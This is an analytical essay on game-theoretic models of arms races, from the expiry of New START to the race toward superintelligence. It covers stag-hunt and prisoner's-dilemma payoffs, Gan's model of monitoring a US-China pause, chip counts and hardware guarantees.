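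*Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models two countries that choose their arms levels simultaneously, see the results and then decide whether to fight. If war is neither very cheap nor very costly, they randomise among three kinds of arms level. Lightly armed "doves" never attack but are sometimes attacked by heavily armed "hawks", while countries at "deterrent" levels in between are strong enough to discourage the hawks. Permanent peace is generally impossible, because if both countries were safe at matching levels, each could save money by arming slightly less without provoking an attack.

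Jackson and Morelli then give the countries some chance of signing a binding settlement after they arm. A higher chance makes peace more likely overall, but also increases the variation in arms levels and makes war more likely when no settlement is available. Since countries also arm to get better terms, both can end up worse off. As in Meirowitz and colleagues' model, the prospect of peace talks can encourage arming. Jackson and Morelli report that their predictions match changes between 1816 and 2000, but so much else changed over that period that the match is weak evidence for their explanation.

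### Terms that can survive a shift

In the example where a fall from 60 to 40 per cent causes war, one set of terms that could keep the peace would slow the shift. If the declining state's chance of winning falls by five percentage points in each of four periods, the rising state can prevent war by giving it 95, 90, 85 and 80 per cent of the benefits in those periods and 30 per cent from then on. The declining state then never gains by fighting, and the rising state gets 5 in total, compared with 3 from war. Phased reductions in weapons could work similarly if each phase is small and the side that will end up weaker gets its compensation early.

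A rising state may also have reason to limit its own weapons. If a limit kept its rival's chance of winning at 55 per cent, the rising state would avoid a war and again get 5. But the limit must remain in force after the first period, because the declining state would have little reason to wait if the rising state could easily abandon it.

Side payments can help when the benefits being divided are too small to compensate the declining state. With the sudden fall to 40 per cent, waiting leaves the declining state with 1.3 less than it could get by fighting. The rising state would gain by paying this amount immediately, but it exceeds the two states' entire benefits for one period, so the rising state would need savings or some other asset. Compensation can also take forms other than money, such as the limits on American and British bases in the Washington treaty.

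A fixed ratio of weapons prevents one source of shifting power, but one side's economy can still grow faster, which will make that side increasingly unhappy with the ratio. Scheduled renegotiation can adjust the terms before that happens, although each side may then arm to improve its position for the next negotiation.

Negotiators also have to consider whether a concession would shift power. Baliga and Sjöström describe a 1996 model by Fearon in which land provides military strength. If each piece of land adds a little strength, one state can gradually take everything without a war. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a one-time war cost of 1 and a chance of winning equal to its share of the land, the state demands another 1 per cent of the total in each period. Its rival gives way each time because each loss is too small to be worth a war.

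War becomes possible if one concession, such as a mountain pass, suddenly makes the recipient much stronger. With a one-time cost of war, even a small jump in power can be enough if the states are patient. Powell shows that a small jump may no longer be enough if war permanently destroys part of the benefits. If it destroys a fifth, only a jump of at least 25 percentage points makes war certain. By the same reasoning, an arms agreement should put its strictest limits on weapons that can quickly give one side a decisive lead or a large advantage from striking first.

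### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without binding limits on their nuclear forces for the first time in more than half a century. The treaty had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to these limits for another year if the United States did too. Donald Trump did not take up the offer.

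The American government argued that the treaty covered too little. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Trump called it a "bad deal" and accused Russia of gross violations. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, objected to a treaty with only one other nuclear power and pointed to China's build-up and Russia's short-range weapons. Russia replied that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

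WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reported that China refused to take part because its forces were much smaller. China had just over 600 warheads, compared with about 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, and experts expected it to have about 1,000 by 2030. A treaty based on the current ratio would preserve China's disadvantage, so China had reason to wait until it was stronger. The United States didn't want to limit its forces while China's were growing, and no ratio between American and Russian weapons could resolve this conflict.

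Just after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need to start talks quickly, and the two countries agreed to restore high-level military contact. The Kremlin's spokesman rejected informally extending the limits. Six months later, nothing had replaced the treaty. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ (2026), in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, cited a source who said the two countries had no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

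The failure of Putin's offer is surprising if the main obstacle was bargaining over terms. The limits already existed and would have lasted only a year, which in Fearon's model gives the two sides little reason to hold out for better terms. The United States may have refused to pressure Russia and China into accepting a wider treaty. It may also have wanted to avoid limits, even for a year. In July 2026, Russia's envoy in Geneva claimed in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026) that Washington wanted to be free to use its reserve nuclear capability. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the envoy had an obvious interest in blaming Washington. But DiNanno also said that extending the treaty would not have benefited the United States, which suggests the American government wanted more than better terms from Russia.

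Verification had weakened too. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia stopped exchanging the required data in 2023. Even so, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, said that American intelligence agencies could tell whether Russia was keeping its promises. The US government had complained about the missing inspections but had never accused Russia of exceeding the limits.

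## What kind of game the race for advanced AI is

Governments and companies racing to build more capable AI can't be sure which game they are playing, because they don't know how much the winner would gain or how likely the winner is to cause a disaster. American and Russian negotiators, by contrast, know roughly what a nuclear warhead can do. The remedy for an AI race depends on which game it is. If each side would hold back once it was sure the other would too, better information or even talk may be enough. If each would race anyway, an agreement needs inspection and a credible response to cheating.

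Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, an AI system that would far outperform humans in almost every field. The most feared disaster is loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain such a system. Loss of control could ruin the country that built the system along with everyone else.

### Gains, losses and costs

In the 2004 model's terms, the gain from arming alone, µ, is what a country or company gets by racing while its rival holds back, such as a military or commercial lead. The loss from being left behind, d, includes falling under the rival's power and suffering any accident the rival causes. The cost of racing, c, includes chips and electricity, the added risk of catastrophe, and anything else a leader dislikes about the race.

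Gan's illustrative payoffs (T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6) give a gain µ of 2.2 (T − R), a loss d of 1.9 (C − S) and a cost c of 1.5 (C − R). Since µ exceeds c, a country with these payoffs is a dominant strategy type, and no promise from its rival would stop it from racing.

Talk alone could work only if µ were below c for nearly every possible rival government or company. In the earlier example with uniform costs, the scheme of Hawks and Doves failed once more than about 5.6 per cent of leaders were dominant strategy types. Raising d from 1.5 to 10 lowered that limit to about 0.6 per cent. People who think falling behind in AI would be ruinous should therefore expect the least from talk.

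The 2004 model also fits AI badly in one respect. It assumes that each player bears only its own cost, which is independent of its rival's. The danger of advanced AI, by contrast, comes from the technology itself and threatens both sides, who estimate it from much the same evidence.

### Where the prisoner's dilemma ends

Gan builds the four payoffs from simpler parts. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the technology is worth another 4. A lone racer gets all the control, while two countries that both race or both hold back get half each. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe, which would destroy the value of both survival and control, is 10 per cent if neither races, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. So

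mutual restraint: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

racing alone: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

If the lone racer's risk is p and the other numbers stay the same, racing alone is worth 5(1 − p) − 0.8. This equals the value of mutual restraint, 2.5, when p is 34 per cent. At lower risks, racing alone beats mutual restraint and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At higher risks, each country prefers mutual restraint, and the game is a stag hunt provided that a country would still rather race than be left behind.

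Whether it would depends on how much danger a second racer adds. Suppose it adds none, so that one racer is as dangerous as two:

| Risk if anyone races | Racing alone | Mutual restraint | Mutual race | Left behind | When a country races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | Always |
| **40%** | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | If the rival is over 33% likely to race |
| **50%** | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | If the rival is over 67% likely to race |
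| **75%** | 0.45 | 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.05 | Never |

The game is a stag hunt from 34 to 70 per cent. Above 70 per cent, a country would hold back even if it knew its rival was racing.

If a second racer adds a lot of danger, the prisoner's dilemma can turn into chicken. With the lone racer's risk still at 20 per cent and the risk of a mutual race above 53 per cent, each country wants to race if the other holds back, but would rather hold back if the other races. In a scenario Gan simulates, a full race carries an 80 per cent risk, and the leading country would not restart its programme in response to a rival's secret advance. So more danger doesn't always make cooperation easier, because a reckless country can exploit a cautious one.

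All these inputs are assumptions, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The 34 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how dangerous AI must be before countries cooperate. If control were worth 2 instead of 4, the threshold would be 20 per cent, and if it were worth 10, about 45 per cent. The threshold also depends on how much control each country expects to have under mutual restraint. A leading country that expected to keep 70 per cent would lose interest in racing alone at a risk of 20 per cent, while a follower that expected 30 per cent would lose interest only at 48 per cent.

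### The argument that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman think the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Advocates of an American race believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue from these beliefs that racing is extremely dangerous.

A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a rival might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Keeping the research secret would stop the rival from stealing it and erasing the lead, but it would also give the rival more reason to attack.

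The advantage also requires AI to improve very fast, since other states could match gradual progress. But the faster a system improves, the less time there is to learn how to control it. Even if the winner keeps control of the system, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which could end the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

If war, loss of control and a domestic seizure of power each had an independent 13 per cent chance of ruining the winner, the combined chance would be about 34 per cent, right at the threshold. But a ruler who expects to command the system may welcome the concentration of power, so the danger of a domestic seizure should deter a democratic government more than an autocrat. Neither can be sure how the other's leaders see that danger.

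Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it is at least 89 per cent sure that its rival will race. In another of the paper's examples, restraint requires much more confidence in the rival. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds, and would hold back only if the chance of a Chinese superintelligence fell below 10 per cent.

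The three dangers don't determine which of these examples is closer to the truth. Katzke and Futerman write that both countries would prefer restraint as long as the dangers were "non-negligible". But with Gan's payoffs, a country facing a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe still prefers to race alone.

### The case for racing

Advocates of racing expect a decisive prize at a tolerable risk. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it. That year, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". If they are right about the prize and the risk is low enough, µ exceeds c, and a country that holds back only makes its rival's victory easier. Some advocates add that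 a big lead would leave time for safety work before the final steps.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two economies has a payoff equal to its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability growth, so both do less of it than would be best for them jointly. However, the payoffs don't include catastrophe, so the result would be the same however great the danger. The paper's reason for leaving it out is that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while loss of control is a prospective one.

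*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes catastrophe but concludes that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a player deploys or delays. When the winner takes nearly everything, waiting is worth little, so players deploy early even when they expect doing so to leave them worse off on average.

Gan's payoffs show how the size of a catastrophe can drop out of the decision. Suppose again that one racer is as dangerous as two. A country whose rival is racing then gains

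2(1 − p) − 0.6

by racing too. This is the half share of control it would get if it survived, minus the extra cost of racing. The value of survival isn't in the formula, because the rival's project puts it at risk either way. A country that is certain its rival will race has no reason to hold back just because the catastrophe would be worse.

The value of survival does affect the choice between racing alone and mutual restraint. At a 20 per cent risk, mutual restraint becomes more attractive than racing alone once survival is worth more than 8, twice the value of control. The game is then a stag hunt. Fear of extinction may not be enough to stop a race that both sides already expect, but it can make mutual restraint an equilibrium they can aim for.

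### When a moratorium is in each side's interest

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how bad a catastrophe must be before self-interested states would stop racing. In its model, a leader and a follower each choose to race or pause. Racing makes victory more likely, but a racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything.

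Suppose the two are level and fairly sure what it takes to win. A state that races against a pausing rival then raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. It prefers to do so unless a catastrophe would cost at least 1.6 times what a safe win is worth. It would pause even against a racing rival if the catastrophe cost 8.9 times as much. The formulas for unequal rivals give these ranges for the cost of a catastrophe:

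| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Both race or both pause | Only the follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
| **73%** | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | Above 4.3 |
| **88%** | Below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The second range is a stag hunt. In the third, a confident leader slows down for safety and the follower takes advantage by cutting corners on safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races, predicts more caution from followers. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

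Roussel and colleagues write that unavoidable races prevail when the rivals are nearly level, but their formulas suggest that this happens when one rival has a moderate lead. When the rivals are level, a race is possible over the widest range of costs, but mutual restraint is also possible over much of that range.

A moratorium between equal rivals becomes possible at about half the cost if the loser keeps 30 per cent of the winner's payoff. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to win has a similar effect. But the model also favours restraint by assuming that pausing removes all the risk and that one side will still win the prize safely afterwards. A pause that left some danger, or that never ended, would be worth less.

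How governments act depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Roussel and colleagues see governments becoming more concerned. In 2023, twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, and President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the American government. In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

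This evidence is dated, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A government can also sign declarations and fund a safety institute while it races, since both are small commitments compared with what it could gain by winning. In late 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. In September 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists were still urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI. Governments take the risk seriously enough to study it, but none of this shows that they would give up a decisive lead to avoid it.

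### What rivals know about each other

Some of the earlier models are about how much safety rivals will sacrifice in a race that nobody can leave. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

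For two teams that consider the other's success as bad as a disaster, their formulas give these risks:

| Range of possible capability | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0 to 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **0 to 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **0 to 4** | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The wider the range of the teams' capabilities, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners, and the lower the risk. Knowledge of those capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will take risks with safety, though weak teams seldom win. If both teams' capabilities are public and nearly equal, a small cut in safety can decide the race, so each team tries to cut more than the other. Less hostile teams take fewer risks.

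Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory very likely. If their measure of decisiveness is 5, a lead of 0.1 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning, and if it is 50, the same lead gives a 99 per cent chance. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more.

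Luck also changes the effect of information. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close take fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private unless the race is highly decisive. In one of their examples, privacy becomes safer above a decisiveness of about 6. The danger grows if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. When neither state knows any capability, two complete enemies choose half as much safety if their precautions matter equally as they would if only the winner's mattered. Each state's caution hurts its chances of winning just as much but provides only half the protection.

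Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the late 1950s as an example of private information. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and Soviet leaders encouraged the belief. The United States built quickly and by 1961 had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The case shows how a mistaken fear of being behind can speed up a race, but the two countries were competing more over the number of missiles than over being first to invent a dangerous technology.

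Neither model lets the players agree to stop. They can show that openness makes an ongoing race more dangerous, but they leave out its value in reassuring countries that would rather not race.

### Disagreement about the danger

So far both sides have faced the same risk and known it. In practice, one country may put the lone racer's risk at 40 per cent and the other at 20. With Gan's other numbers, the first country prefers mutual restraint and the second is a dominant strategy type, although they want the same things.

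Such a mismatch can be likely even if governments are worried on average. Suppose two governments form their estimates independently, and each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 60 per cent. The average is 35 per cent, just above the threshold, but there is a 73 per cent chance that at least one estimate falls below it.

Governments that share evidence will disagree less, but small differences can still matter near the threshold. If a country thinks the risk is 36 per cent and that a second racer would add nothing to it, racing alone is only slightly worse for that country than mutual restraint, so it will race if it thinks its rival is more than about 13 per cent likely to race. A rival reading the same evidence could easily put the risk at 33 per cent. As in Acharya and Ramsay's model, two governments can both be in a stag hunt and still be unable to rely on each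 other's restraint.

*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that what one country considers a reasonable hedge can look like aggression to another. Even within one government, military planners, intelligence analysts and scientists may judge the same uncertainty differently.

Warnings alone may not convince a rival of the danger. Aumann's objection applies to them too, since a country that intended to race would issue the same warnings as one that was sincerely alarmed. An experiment that the rival can repeat is more persuasive, because the rival does not have to trust the sender.

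### More rivals, and companies

Additional rivals make restraint harder in two ways. First, they raise the chance that at least one rival is a dominant strategy type. If each of five rivals has a 5 per cent chance of being one, that chance is 23 per cent, which would be just enough to make country A arm in the stag hunt table near the start, if one armed rival did as much harm as several. Second, each player gets less from restraint. If five equal countries shared control under Gan's assumptions, each would want to race alone until the risk reached 56 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for two countries.

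In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, five completely hostile teams with capabilities between 0 and 2 cause a disaster at least 60 per cent of the time, whatever they know about each other. Adding teams can reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

Companies may have less reason than governments to fear a catastrophe, because a company can lose only its own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two such firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

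When this risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing, in which the firms advance no faster than safety does, are equilibria. When the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing no longer is. As the risk rises, the game therefore changes from something like a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, and then to a game in which self-interest rules out a permanent race.

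Suppose racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year, and safety research can keep up with half that speed. Pacing then lowers their profit growth by about 10 percentage points a year. If the firms start level with each other and with safety research, they prefer pacing together to racing together only if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 10 per cent a year. Firms that cared about the harm to everyone else would accept pacing at a lower risk. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their capabilities until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

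Fudenberg and Koh note that Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. These statements don't show which game the companies are in, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to a race. A better test would be whether a company slowed down when it was confident that its rivals had.

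Unlike rival states, companies in the same country share a government that can change their payoffs by fining them for racing. But a fine would not apply to foreign competitors, and a government that fears a foreign lead may be unwilling to impose it.

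## What an agreement to limit the AI race would need

If two governments would each race regardless of what the other did, an agreement to stop has to deter secret racing and still be worth joining. Gan works out when a pause in AI development can do both. Gan's scenario comes from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Under it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train AI only in audited centres.

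### From joining to restarting

Gan's game has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and if the follower refuses, both race. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. If only one advances, inspectors detect it at random, at an average rate of m detections a month. If the other country learns of it in time, it can restart its own programme or stay paused.

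With Gan's payoffs, that country will restart, so a cheat cares about the chance of discovery within the response window, which is w months long. The chance of escaping discovery for that long is e^(−mw). To deter cheating, it must be no more than 1.5/2.2, or 68 per cent. Taking logarithms gives

m ≥ 0.383/w.

Gan sets the follower's window to the time the follower would need to catch up with a paused leader. This is initially 12 months, so deterrence requires 0.032 findings a month.

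The countries' willingness to join sets an upper limit on monitoring. Monitoring that produces m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. An agreement can therefore hold only if there is enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive while leaving each country at least as well off as in a race. The two limits are equal when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.9 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

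### Why the time to respond shrinks

A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up because it gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. As it closes the gap, it has less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts later begins from the same capability but moves faster. The visible gap between the countries stays the same while the window shrinks:

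| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost of monitoring | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| **12** | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| **18** | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| **24** | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The window reaches its critical length at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. Other assumptions move the date:

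| Change from the baseline | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Restarting takes two months** | 10.9 |
| **Computing power doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **Both sides do the same safety research** | 25.5 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never |

The figure of 31.8 marks the end of the model's range, not the collapse of the agreement. By then, a cheat no longer has time to catch up before Gan's 36-month pause is scheduled to end. Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

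Restraint becomes more valuable if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's simulations, this matching cuts the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that cut to the game's assumed risk of 10 per cent raises the value of restraint from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.4 months. The extra inspections cancel the benefit if they raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

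Gan treats the growth of computing power as given, but an agreement could limit it. If neither side added chips during the pause, a breakout in month 24 would take as long as one in month 0, and the window would stay at 12 months or more. This limit would leave less computing power for customers and safety research, and inspectors would have to watch chip factories as well as data centres.

### Rivals that are nearly level

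Much of the leader's time to respond comes from the follower's dependence on copying. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader and did all its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the baseline cost. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start.

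A bigger lead can make up for a rival's computing power. If the follower copies nothing and has as much computing power as the leader, a pause can start if the leader is at least 11.6 months ahead. If the follower has a quarter as much, 4.9 months is enough. After the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported Trump's claim that the United States was at least a year ahead. If he is right, Gan's baseline understates the starting window. If the lead is only six months, a pause with a follower that copies nothing could start only if the follower had at most about 36 per cent of the leader's computing power.

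If two countries are level, whichever one cheats is ahead from the first day, so no amount of monitoring can find the breakout before it overtakes. Gan therefore asks how large a secret lead has to be before it is decisive. Suppose it takes as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in the first Δ months after AI automates machine-learning engineering. If a country starts cheating in month d of the pause, its rival has

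12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)]

months to respond. With Δ = 12, that is 12 months at the start and 7.0 a year later, and cooperation is possible until month 12.4. If six months of progress is decisive, an agreement can never start. If it takes 18, cooperation is possible until month 22.8.

The last date also depends on how a race would divide control. If the leader would win 55 per cent of control instead of half, the follower gains less from restraint and is more tempted to cheat, so the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. A leader that wants a long pause may have to offer a weaker follower something extra.

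### When a race is too dangerous to resume

The game assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but the chance is 80 per cent in the scenario it is based on. At 80 per cent, a mutual race is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. A country that waits while the other races loses 0.2 and keeps some chance of survival, so waiting must be worth more than −0.2. The leader would therefore keep waiting even after discovering a breakout. The follower would know this, so inspections could not deter it from breaking out.

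Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. After 6.1 months, restarting becomes better than waiting, so the threat to restart becomes credible. But a safer race also reduces what the countries gain by avoiding one, while the response window continues to shrink. By month 10.4, the gain no longer justifies the necessary monitoring. At the scenario's level of risk, the threat of a restart can therefore sustain the agreement only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, and something else would have to sustain it for the first half-year.

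If full-speed development by the leader carried a 25 per cent risk instead of 75 per cent, the threat would be credible from the start, but cooperation would be worth less. The agreement would last only until month 0.1 at the baseline monitoring cost, and until month 5.3 at half that cost.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Its payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, and small changes to them can greatly affect the results. If a secret advance were worth 4 instead of 3.2, the critical window would be 12.5 months, and the agreement could not start.

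The model may be too pessimistic because of how it defines a successful breakout. Gan assumes that a country loses its position once the follower overtakes the paused frontier. But in the simulation, when a follower cheats from the start and overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, this breakout gives the follower no decisive advantage.

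Gan's main results also make a pause look safer by assuming that the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches that level, for example because it can then protect the world from other systems. On this assumption, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe to 7 per cent, but the chance is 79 per cent if the slower country's programme continues and stays dangerous.

The inspectors in the model never raise false alarms, and the cost of monitoring doesn't include the harm from any military secrets they might learn. The model also covers one review of the agreement at a time. Repeated renewals might make cooperation easier because each side would have future benefits to lose.

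Even when both conditions hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because monitoring only turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. At the minimum level of monitoring, the slightest suspicion makes a country race, because even if its partner complies, it expects to gain no more by complying than by cheating. Raising initial monitoring from 0.032 to 0.04 findings a month would cost each country another 0.22, but each would then comply unless it thought its rival more than 36 per cent likely to cheat. Reassuring messages can then help, although they would achieve nothing without the inspectors.

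### Chip counts, audits and hardware guarantees

Gan's rate of findings does not depend on the inspection method, and the rates of independent methods add up. Chip counts that produced 0.012 findings a month and audits that produced 0.020 would together produce 0.032. That would be just enough for deterrence at the start of the pause, but less than half of the rate needed by month 24.

The main methods differ in what they could find and what they would reveal. The entries below follow from how each one would work, since no AI treaty has yet put them to the test:

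| Method | What it could detect | How soon | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip counts** | Undeclared chips, or chips missing from a declared stock | At the next count, perhaps before training starts | Size and location of data centres |
| **Data-centre audits** | Forbidden training on declared chips | At the next audit, or sooner with continuous records | Research methods, customers, military users |
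| **Hardware guarantees** | Rule-breaking on chips that carry the device | Potentially at once | Little about the work itself, but a good deal about chip designs and factories |

Counting chips cannot show how they are used. In Gan's model, a laboratory at full speed puts half its computing power into making AI more capable and 5 per cent into safety, leaving 45 per cent for customers. Customers keep using AI during the pause, so a country could move some of their share to secret research without changing the number of chips. Counting by territory would also miss chips that a country rents abroad.

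Auditors can look for such a shift, but they need to tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same machines. The same problem made interwar aircraft factories hard to inspect. The more closely auditors examine the work, the more they learn about commercial methods and government users. Frequent visits help them detect a shift sooner but also expose more of this information.

Hardware guarantees are meant to avoid this trade-off. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a proposed "guarantee processor" built into each AI chip. It could produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done or would do, such as whether its use complied with an agreed limit. If the device revealed nothing else, it would come close to the kind of inspection that always makes a deal possible in Coe and Vaynman's model.

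Some versions could also block forbidden uses. Unlike under Gan's monitoring, a cheat with blocked chips could not gamble on a secret advance. Blocking would also give rivals a new reason for fear. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit a deliberate flaw in such a mechanism to restrict the other's chips.

Each side would therefore have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial designs to be inadequate, since manufacturers made them quickly and for lower stakes. Governments could together review an open design or develop a new one, justifying every choice so that a hidden weakness would be harder to insert. If they trusted each other too little for that, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would shut down whenever the two processors' outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think it would be tolerable for the cost of security to rise from, say,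 5 per cent of a chip's price to 10 per cent.

Even a trusted design needs supervision in the factory. The proposal includes cameras, on-site representatives of each major bloc and independent tests of every guarantee processor. Inspectors would also take about one finished device in a thousand to examine much more closely. They would then have a 63 per cent chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, about twice what deterrence requires with Gan's payoffs. They would discover it before anyone had used the chips, which leaves more time to respond than an audit of work already under way. Small-scale violations could involve too few devices for sampling to find reliably.

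Existing chips are a more immediate difficulty because they lack the device. Aarne and Petrie propose an international register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, with national intelligence agencies looking for anything missing from it. Hardware guarantees would therefore still require counting chips. Aarne and Petrie think a basic system could grow fairly quickly, but that very high assurance would take time. If the device arrived only halfway through a pause, audits would have to cover the months before then.

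### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Diplomacy between the United States and China has not yet reached the stage of choosing inspectors. In May 2026, around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing, the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* reported that the two countries would hold formal talks on AI. Both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology.

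During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the talks were named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an emergency channel was added for communicating about incidents. The American account, a White House fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), said the dialogue would cover risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) carried the same account. However, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

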